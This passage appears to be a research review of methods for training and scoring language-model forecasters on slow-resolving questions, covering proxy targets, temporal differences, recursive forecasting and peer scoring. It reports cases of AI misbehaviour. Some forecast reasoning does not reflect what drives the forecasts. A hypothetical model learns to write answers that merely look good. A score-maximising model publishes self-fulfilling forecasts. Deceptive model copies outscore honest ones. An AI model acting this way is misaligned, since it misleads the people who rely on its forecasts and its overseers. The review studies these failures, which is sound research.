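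This is consistent with the OpenForecaster result, because training can improve a model's calibration and still leave it overconfident. The trained Qwen3, for example, was still off by 10 percentage points on Metaculus questions. Probes might correct some of the remaining error, but researchers must train them on resolved questions too (3,945 for one pair of models), so their reliability on questions that resolve slowly is as uncertain as that of the forecasts.

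Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects what produces the forecast. They removed articles from the model's evidence, and in 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast most, the reasoning did not change accordingly. When they inserted false articles, the reasoning failed to show the articles' influence only about 3% of the time. A larger model from the same family mostly gave the same answer with the same confidence whether it reasoned first or answered immediately. When the outcome is decades away, people would like to judge a forecast by the argument for it, but a model's written argument may have had little to do with its forecast.

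### Calibration on other tasks

If a model learns a general habit of stating honest probabilities, its calibration should also improve on tasks it has not trained on. Some evidence supports this. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult exam questions. In *Future-as-Label*, a model trained only on automatically generated questions improved on questions people wrote for Metaculus.

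A related experiment shows that the transfer can be incomplete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tabulates the results of Damani and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions and state its confidence. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to find the answer. They compared a reward for correctness alone with one that added a Brier term.

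| Calibration error | Untrained | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions, on average | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the Brier term, the model was almost perfectly calibrated on questions like those in training. On the other sets, its error was half that of the untrained model but still seven times as large as on the familiar questions. A developer who tested only on familiar questions would have greatly overestimated how well calibrated the model was on the others.

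These tests also cover a different kind of uncertainty from forecasting. An exam question already has an answer, and the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to answer correctly, whereas no amount of knowledge would settle today whether two states will go to war by 2050.

A model could become better calibrated on other tasks without learning to judge each case well. Untrained models are often overconfident, so a model could improve on many tests just by becoming more cautious, but the same caution would make its estimates for rare events worse. For instance, taking the square root of the odds turns an overconfident 90% into 75%, but it also turns a well-founded 0.1% into 3%. Average calibration error would barely reflect this mistake, because test sets contain few events that improbable.

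### How far ahead the training questions looked

The questions that matter most here resolve over decades. The training questions in these studies resolved far sooner.

| Study | Horizon in training | Test against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | the rest of a football game | the same |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | median of 8 days | median of 6 days |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | days to several weeks | days to several weeks |
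| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | from a random date in a market's life to its close | markets due to close before the researchers built the test |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | news articles stop a month before resolution | the same, on events up to August 2025 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | same set of questions as OpenForecaster | held-out questions from that set |
| Thinking Machines, with Mantic | at most about 16 months | one quarterly tournament |

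None of these studies tested whether training on questions that resolve soon improves forecasts over much longer horizons. OpenForecaster's developers asked the model about events up to 2028, but since the outcomes were unknown, they measured whether its answers were consistent with one another.

*AlphaBet* comes closest to a comparison by horizon. Training on several dates instead of one improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the event's close, and the improvement rose steadily to 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before. This suggests that training on outcomes can improve earlier, more uncertain forecasts. But the training included forecasts from those earlier dates, so the result does not show that the skill extends beyond the range of the training data.

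Developers could already run a modest test of transfer by training one model only on questions that resolve within two weeks and another on questions that take six months, then comparing both on new six-month questions. If the first model did nearly as well as the second, two-week questions would look like a reasonable substitute for six-month ones.

Even with success at six months, models with identical short-range forecasts could have different long-range ones. Mantic's model, for example, describes several scenarios for when an event might happen, and software combines them into a curve that gives the probability by any date. The curve gives a probability even for 2050, but training scores only the probability at the question's deadline. Suppose that two models both give a war a 2% chance within a year. If one forecast keeps the yearly risk constant and the other halves it every year,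 the chances over 25 years are about 40% and 4%. Both models would still receive the same reward on a one-year question, whatever happens.

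## Market prices and later forecasts in place of the outcome

Developers who train a model on outcomes must wait 25 years to reward a 25-year forecast. To train it sooner, they can use a proxy target, a stand-in for the true outcome. Two proxy targets are often available before the question resolves: the price on a prediction market, and a later forecast made with more information, possibly by the model itself.

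### Less noise, more bias

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and its market price is close to 30 cents. A model trained on the outcome gets only a 0 or a 1 as its target. The variance of that outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a single outcome typically misses the true probability by about 46 percentage points. A price that is typically off by 5 points has a variance of 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller.

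This advantage disappears when there are many similar questions, because luck averages out but a mistake that traders make on every question does not. The table assumes that each price has a random error of 5 points, which varies between questions, and a shared error of 5 points, which could arise if traders overestimate all events of this kind.

| Similar questions | Typical error of the average outcome | Typical error of the average price |
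|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 5.0 points |

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off in a simulation. They suggest training on prices when there are few similar questions and on outcomes when there are many. By that rule, prices suit one-off questions, but the shared error is also hardest to measure on those questions.

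Prices also limit what a model can learn. If the reward depends on the squared gap between forecast and price, the model does best by predicting the price. It might beat the market slightly by smoothing out random errors in prices, but it will copy the predictable ones. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained only on prices will have difficulty beating the market.

Prices are least reliable on questions about improbable events that take years to resolve. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs within 25 years costs 3 cents, when the true risk is 0.1%. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and will almost certainly receive $1, but only after 25 years. That is a return of about 0.1% a year, so few traders would correct the price. A model trained on this price would learn an estimate of the risk that is 30 times too high.

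### Two attempts to train on prices

Levy trained small language models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, most of which had not yet resolved. Each model read a short news summary and gave a probability, and its reward was higher the closer its answer was to the current market price. The measure was cross-entropy, the expected log score if the market price were the true probability. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69.

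| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | |

The smallest model scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, but Claude scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The test measured agreement with the market rather than accuracy, so a model would have lost points for correctly disagreeing with the market. Larger models did not consistently score better, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in a way that met the question's criteria. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

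Levy also tested how much noise slows learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one model on the correct answers. For another, Levy replaced each answer with a random draw of 0 or 100, so that an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right. The second averaged about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. In a separate experiment on resolved forecasting questions, training on outcomes led models to forecast 50% every time.

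These comparisons, however, put training on outcomes at a disadvantage. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted dividing rewards by their spread, the step in GRPO that makes models overconfident. With noisy targets, that step pushes an answer of 60 towards 100, so the second model would probably have done badly even with much more data.

Levy has since switched to training on real outcomes. A later essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, explains that prices made training more stable but introduced "limits and biases". Models trained on heavily traded questions improved quickly on those questions but generalised poorly to others. Levy suspects that the models learned to find other people's forecasts online, which doesn't work for questions that few people have discussed. After training on outcomes, with search tools restricted to older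 pages, the open model DeepSeek V3.1 outperformed much larger commercial models on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026. The tools and training questions changed along with the target, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using outcomes.

Developers can also combine the outcome with a market price. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced company mergers would end well for shareholders. Their training target was a weighted average of the outcome and the probability implied by the share price seven days after the forecast date. The market's weight was 30% when a deal was announced and fell to zero as the deal approached its end. On 404 later deals, the model's Brier score was 0.151 with this blend and 0.181 without it. The market's implied probabilities scored 0.199 after a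 correction for miscalibration, so the model outperformed the market despite training partly on its prices.

This is good evidence that prices can help when outcomes remain most of the target. But the score gave successful and failed deals equal total weight, although failures were much rarer. Someone who knew only how often deals succeed would do best on it by always answering 50%. The score therefore favors forecasts near 50% more than an ordinary Brier score does, and blending in a price moves the targets away from 0% and 100%. Mergers also have hundreds of precedents and usually finish within months.

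### Why tomorrow's forecast can train today's

The seven-day delay gave traders time to react to the news. Later forecasts generally make better targets because they are based on more information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), market prices and language models both became more accurate as resolution approached.

A later forecast is also a fair target, at least if a rational forecaster makes it. Suppose that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. A debate next month is equally likely to go well, which would raise the chance to 70%, or badly, which would lower it to 50%. The expected forecast after the debate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, the same as today's. If the forecaster expected to say 65% next month, they would already have reason to say 65% now. In symbols,

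pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁],

where pₜ is today's probability, pₜ₊₁ is the next one, and E is the average over everything the forecaster might learn in between. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

In this example, the outcome and next month's forecast both average 60%, so a model could learn the right probability from either. But the outcome has a variance of 0.24, while next month's forecast has a variance of 0.01. The forecast is a much less noisy target because chance events between the debate and election day don't affect it.

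The property holds on average, but the typical revision may still go in one direction. If there is a 10% chance of war within a year, spread evenly, the forecast should fall to about 5% after six peaceful months. This fall is balanced by the 5% chance that war has broken out by then, which would send the forecast to 100%. A model trained only on peaceful periods would learn from the falls without the jumps, and so would give war too low a probability from the start. The same would happen with any catastrophe that has never occurred while people were collecting forecasts.

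Language models do not reliably have this property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments by Falck and colleagues in which modern models violated it on artificial data. *Martingale Score* (2025) introduces a test of whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next revision. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents, treating an agent as entrenched if its high beliefs tend to rise further and as over-reacting if they tend to fall back. If a model with either fault trains on its own later forecasts, its training targets will be biased. But passing the test doesn't prove skill, since a model that always answers 50% passes by never revising.

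### Temporal-difference learning

Programs have learned from their own later predictions since at least 1959, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program did so. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) gave the first formal analysis of this approach and illustrated it with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, whereas a forecaster who learns from outcomes has to wait until Saturday.

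The simplest version of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimated probability in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each estimate moves. At the last step, the outcome (0 or 1) replaces V(s′).

Suppose a model forecasts an election once a month, α is 0.1, and the candidate it expected to win loses in November. Each revised forecast is the probability the model would give a candidate in the same position at a later election.

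| Month | Forecast | Next forecast or outcome | Revised by temporal differences | Revised by the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 50% | 60% | 51% | 45% |
| August | 60% | 55% | 59.5% | 54% |
| September | 55% | 80% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| October | 80% | 0% | 72% | 72% |

The model can make the first three temporal-difference revisions before the election. The upset then lowers only the October estimate, whereas learning from the outcome lowers all four. After more elections, the lower October estimate will bring down September's, then August's, then July's.

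Sutton shows why it can help to ignore part of the outcome and learn from later predictions. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain board position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to this bad one, and the player then wins by luck. A player who learned from the outcome would rate the new position as winning, but one who learned from the estimate for the next position would correctly rate it as bad. Sutton also simulated random walks along a row of positions and tested how well different methods learned to estimate the chance of finishing at one end, from only ten walks at a time. Every version that used later predictions was more accurate than learning from outcomes alone.

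The method can fail if the description of the situation leaves out something important. If the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one, its average record is misleading. Political situations often have this problem. A model may give two countries the same 20% risk of war, but for different reasons that matter later.

The final outcome is also essential. If a model gives every question about 2100 a 20% chance and never changes those forecasts, there are no differences between successive forecasts for it to learn from. With the simplest rule, information from an outcome moves back only one step each time the model goes through a similar sequence, so it would take 25 passes to reach the first of 25 yearly forecasts. Developers can speed this up by working backwards through the sequence, but only once it is complete.

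### Reaching rare events in stages

Temporal differences can be especially useful for rare events. Suppose that one dispute in ten leads to an ultimatum, one ultimatum in ten to mobilisation, and one mobilisation in ten to war. The chance that a dispute ends in war is then 0.1%. With 1,000 observed cases at each stage, a model could estimate the three rates and multiply them to get this chance, with a typical error of about 16% of the true value. To get the same precision by counting wars, it would need to follow about 37,000 disputes to the end.

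In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general result of this kind for systems with n situations. In the systems they study, estimating a rare event from complete histories can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with n. With temporal differences, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³, and it need not include a complete path to the event.

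The proof requires that fairly probable steps connect the situations, that large jumps are very rare, and that the data include enough cases of every situation. The last requirement is the hardest to meet in world politics. If a historian has only 1,000 disputes, about 100 will lead to ultimatums and ten to mobilisations, and multiplying the three rates will be no more precise than counting wars. The method's advantage comes from additional cases at the later stages. When Cheng and Weare sampled situations as often as they naturally occur, the error grew exponentially, and with 80 situations the method usually produced no estimate.

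*Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) also applies the idea to questions that resolve slowly, predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. Survival studies follow many people through the same stages, but forecasters can observe the approach to an AI catastrophe in only one world.

### Recursive forecasting

A model might be able to make good long-range forecasts and still not do so. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun imagines a model called Requiem whose developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could check forecasts of up to a month against events, but for longer ones they had another model immediately judge how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately up to a month ahead, but beyond that it learned only to write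 answers that look good. Its long-range answers are more polished than its short-range ones, but they ignore things it would otherwise consider.

Arun proposes to replace the long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October. The developers use this answer to score the August one.
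3. On 7 October, it predicts the election result. The developers use this answer to score the September one.
4. On 7 November, the developers score the October answer against the result.

Arun argues that a model that maximizes only its next reward would do best to be truthful. In October, the model does best by reporting its honest probability, because the developers score it against the result. In September, it does best by reporting the October forecast it expects. Since it can expect that forecast to be honest, the expected forecast equals its honest probability in September, by the expected-update property. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its October forecast, it would have an incentive in October to avoid that mistake.

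The argument depends on using a scoring rule such as the Brier or log score, which rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of the possible later forecasts. A score based on the absolute difference between the forecast and the later one would reward reporting the median. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of war, the median forecast after six months is 5%, so the model would score best by reporting half the true risk.

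This is close to temporal-difference learning, but that method aims to make a model more skilful, whereas Arun mainly wants honest answers from a model that is already skilful, perhaps before any training on the chain. The model must therefore believe that the developers will score it this way. A comment on *higher order forecasts*, an essay on forecasting platforms, suggests a similar chain for people, in which they would forecast each year what the next year's forecast will be. It suggests this because people have little incentive to work hard on a question about 2050.

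Arun proposes recursive forecasting but reports no experiment, and no later test of the full chain appears to have been published. The merger study by Jajal and colleagues comes closest, but it used a later market price for only part of the target, and every deal in its training set had already ended.

A bias can also grow along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimistic answers and, under the Brier score, adds 2 percentage points to its prediction of its next forecast. If the unbiased probability is 60%, it gives 62% in October, 64% in September and 66% in August. Over 25 yearly steps, the same bias would turn a 0.1% chance into about 50%. Under the log score, a similar bias multiplies small probabilities. If each step raises them by about 11%, a 0.1% chance becomes about 1.4% after 25 steps. If the model instead lacks information about elections, Arun expects the error to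 enter the chain only once.

Arun expects training to correct an accumulating bias, since each forecast would on average be higher than the next. The developers could notice this drift fairly soon. If revisions are typically about 10 points, detecting a drift of 2 points would take about 100 independent revisions, while detecting a 2-point bias in forecasts near 60% would take about 2,400 outcomes. But a constant error produces no drift. If the model says 70% throughout when the true chance is 60%, its forecasts stay consistent until the question resolves, so an error on a question about 2100 could remain hidden until the end of the century.

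### Forecasts that change the outcome

Arun sets out several conditions for the method to work. Developers must be able to observe the true outcome and still control the reward when the question resolves, because otherwise the forecasts only need to agree with one another. The forecasts must also have little effect on the event.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because someone made it. Arun imagines several AI companies that ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that being the only slow one is too risky, so it speeds up and the forecast comes true.

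A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't change the probability. Suppose that publishing a 30% chance of a race would lead to a 30% chance, while publishing 95% would cause enough alarm to make it 95%. Both forecasts would be calibrated. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 for the second, so a model that optimises only its score would publish the second and make the race much more likely. In general, such a model would publish whichever forecast makes the outcome most certain, whether or not that outcome is good.

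A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that make it look wrong. If a model gives an epidemic a 40% chance and the government responds with measures that cut the risk to 5%, the forecast will look far too high, even though it was right about the risk without the warning. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to give lower probabilities to the disasters that people act to prevent.

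These problems affect any published forecast, including market prices. A chain of forecasts gives them more chances to occur, and Arun thinks they become much harder to handle if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Developers could keep the forecasts secret until resolution, but then nobody could use them to prevent a catastrophe. One remedy Arun mentions is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that question can never resolve once developers publish the answer.

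## Scoring forecasts by agreement and by consistency

Some questions never resolve. Nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate, because the government did not impose one. Other questions resolve too late to reward the forecaster. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that need no outcome. Some of these scores compare a forecaster's answers with other people's, and others compare them with the forecaster's own answers to related questions.

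### Predicting what others will predict

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong track records, dividing them into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The scheme resembles a contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. The danger is that forecasters will settle on an answer that has nothing to do with the truth.

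Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match. Any shared answer is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Anna and Bob both say 0, Charlie would lose the prize by saying 500 million, however good his model.

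Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. They can no longer win by agreeing on 0, so their only chance is to do the work too and arrive at 500 million. They don't need to know who the diligent forecaster is, and the argument also holds for larger groups. But it assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same number, which is doubtful for one-off questions because careful forecasters can choose different reference classes.

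The scheme can fail in other ways, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge:

- Forecasters who expect the other group to be biased will do best by imitating the bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit people known to be well calibrated, so that nobody has a reason to expect bias.
- Someone with evidence that the other group lacks will do best by ignoring it. Large groups that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain foreign-language article, the group will miss it only 0.5% of the time.
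- People may be lazy, or arrange their answers with a friend in the other group. Organisers can keep the groups anonymous and require everyone to contribute to the discussion.

The remedy for bias works only for bias that forecasters suspect. If everyone honestly makes the same mistake, their forecasts will agree and they will all score well. The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* excludes this case by assuming that each person's evidence is right on average. Forecasters' track records cannot confirm that assumption for slow questions, because those records come from questions that resolved much sooner.

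### Two tests with people

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon resolve. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and recruited 17 superforecasters as a fourth. Everyone answered ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away, on topics such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The most accurate participants won prizes, except in the control group.

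| Group | People | Basis for the prizes | Error of best estimates | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are group medians, on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better. On best estimates, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the control group. The reciprocal and Brier groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey. People therefore seem about as motivated when they expect their forecasts to be compared with experts' forecasts as when they expect them to be compared with the outcome.

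Reciprocal scoring appears to do slightly worse in the last column, but the measure used there is poor. Participants estimated five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th, and the measure adds up the squared distances of all five from the outcome. This rewards narrow ranges whether or not the evidence justifies them, and the Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about calibration.

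It also did not test the hardest part of the problem. The reciprocal group tried to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict the outcome. On a question about 2100, those superforecasters would also have only other people's forecasts to match.

The second study used the method on questions that could not resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first without any sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two packages). The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

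Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order the best single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest the difference may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasts of total deaths resolved, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, compared with almost 379,000 recorded deaths. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two teams can therefore agree closely about policies and still be badly wrong about the epidemic. The teams had also drawn on published epidemiological models, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

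In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay participants without knowing the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with their own evidence and states a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser then uses the last forecast in place of the outcome.

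Suppose a participant changes the market's probability from p to q, and the last forecast is r. The payment is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the expected improvement in the log score if r is the true probability. Someone who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the last forecast is 70% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. A group therefore can't profit by agreeing on a lazy answer, as Anna, Bob and Charlie could.

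The last forecaster can stand in for the truth because they have the most information. As with the later forecasts in the previous section, an honest participant expects a better-informed person to agree with them on average. But here participants can also influence the forecast that determines their payment. Agreement on a confident forecast pays more than agreement on an uncertain one, so someone might exaggerate to pull later forecasters towards certainty.

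Srinivasan and colleagues prove that participants can't expect to earn more by exaggerating if enough people with evidence of their own forecast after them. If k such people are needed, the last k participants have too few after them, so the organiser pays them a flat fee. The market closes at a random time, so participants don't know in advance whether they will be among the last k. If the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing after each forecast and k is 10, each participant has a 71% chance of being paid for accuracy.

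The proof assumes that participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and that they have a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had no private evidence. It also assumes that others can infer a person's evidence from their forecast, and that each piece of evidence is informative without being overwhelming. The evidence must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is known, one participant's evidence reveals nothing more about another's. Two people who rely on the same mistaken article violate this condition. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that proofs for ordinary prediction markets rely on nearly the same assumptions. But an ordinary market eventually pays according to the outcome, so a shared mistake costs its traders money.

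Conditional independence has an implausible consequence for slow questions. Suppose each person's evidence about a possible war points the right way 60% of the time. If the evidence were conditionally independent, 100 people could combine it to get the right answer about 98% of the time, and 400 people could be almost certain. Yet no number of people today could be almost certain whether two states will go to war by 2100, since many of the causes lie in the future. People have evidence only about the present situation, which may be misleading for all of them at once. The last forecast could still be a good summary of what people know today, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

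Honesty is also not the only equilibrium, since in theory participants could all swap the meanings of yes and no and be paid just as well. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible, but they report no experiment and name empirical tests as the most important next step.

Two related methods also score answers without known outcomes. In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and they score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu, Wang and Chen proposed in 2020, use other people's forecasts to infer a probable outcome, then correct the score for the estimated error rate of such inferences. Estimating that error rate requires many comparable questions, which are hard to find for one-off events.

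### When the peers are copies of one model

A developer could train a language model with these methods by using copies of the model as one another's peers. This would cost little, but the copies would share many errors. Suppose every copy's forecast is 15 percentage points too high, plus a random error of about 5 points that varies between copies. Rewarding each copy for matching the others' median could eliminate the random error, which would reduce the typical total error from 15.8 points to 15. The shared error doesn't affect how closely the copies agree, so this training would not correct it.

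The argument about Anna also fails. It requires one forecaster who works hard regardless of what the others do. But the same model produces all the answers, so the copies can coordinate without communicating, and if one takes a shortcut, the rest probably will too.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three overestimated the probability of yes, by averages of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. If they had been scored by their agreement with one another, this shared bias would have gone largely unpenalized.

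Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and concluded that they work like a single oracle with some noise. But this figure overstates how much their mistakes have in common, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. A surprising outcome therefore gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. If every event had a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters' estimates missed it by independent random amounts of about 10 points, their errors under this definition would still have a correlation of 0.96.

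*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed substantially in their errors, and more accurate models agreed more. If the same is true of forecasts, agreement between models may become a less reliable sign of truth as the models improve.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a method of this kind on language models, although with exam-style questions rather than forecasts. An "expert" model, which can be very small, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, both before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

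ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

An informative answer should make other answers easier to predict, including wrong ones, because someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with a score based on this idea. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring was about sixty times smaller.

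The method was less reliable when most participants were wrong. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of one model and instructed some to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but with one of the experts, two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. An honest mistake that most copies share could presumably outscore the correct answer in the same way. The method's theorems do not cover collusion.

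The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about wars and governments are probably more like humanities questions than mathematics questions.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) reports better results for 12 agents that rated one another's answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, these ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the agents' self-ratings. But the agents may have known the test from their training data, and the paper acknowledges that a group could agree and still be wrong.

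Developers could reduce the problem by having the model predict the forecasts of a panel that has been accurate on resolved questions, as in the first study by Karger and colleagues. The model would then learn the panel's judgment, including any mistakes its members share about questions that take a long time to resolve.

### Probabilities that permit a sure profit

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. The rules of probability constrain the answers to related questions, so researchers can show that some sets of answers are mistaken without knowing what will happen.

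Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold until June and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will not. These answers are incoherent. A trader could sell the model a $1 ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out $1, for a sure profit of 20 cents.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the size of such a profit as a score. They calculate it for a market that pays according to the log score. If the model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the largest sure profit is

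−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If both forecasts are 60%, the trader makes a sure profit of 0.041 by moving them both to 50%. If the ceasefire holds, the trader loses 0.182 on the first question and gains 0.223 on the second. If it breaks down, the trader gains 0.223 on the first and loses 0.182 on the second. A consistent pair, such as 60% and 40%, allows no sure profit.

Since models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit when a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. The score is more sensitive to differences near 0% and 100%, but the threshold still allows large relative errors about rare events. A model might give a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and its negation 99%, which implies a 1% chance of catastrophe. These two estimates of the catastrophe's probability differ by a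 factor of ten, but the sure profit is only about 0.005, so they don't count as a violation.

There are ten checks in all. One requires the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Another requires that if one event implies a second, the second must be at least as probable. The conditional check requires that

P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B).

To be consistent, a model that gives a 20% chance of an election this year and a 50% chance that the opposition wins if there is one must give a 10% chance that the opposition wins an election this year.

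### Consistency and accuracy

To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

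| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets, but the negation check was misleading on the news questions. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38) than the combined checks did. The comparison covered few forecasters and ranked whole models rather than individual forecasts. A model's consistent answers about 2100 are therefore only weak evidence that those particular answers are accurate.

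Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove any sure profit from betting against them. This made the answers more consistent on the checks the system used, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy as measured by the Brier score. Consistency may therefore be mostly a by-product of good forecasting.

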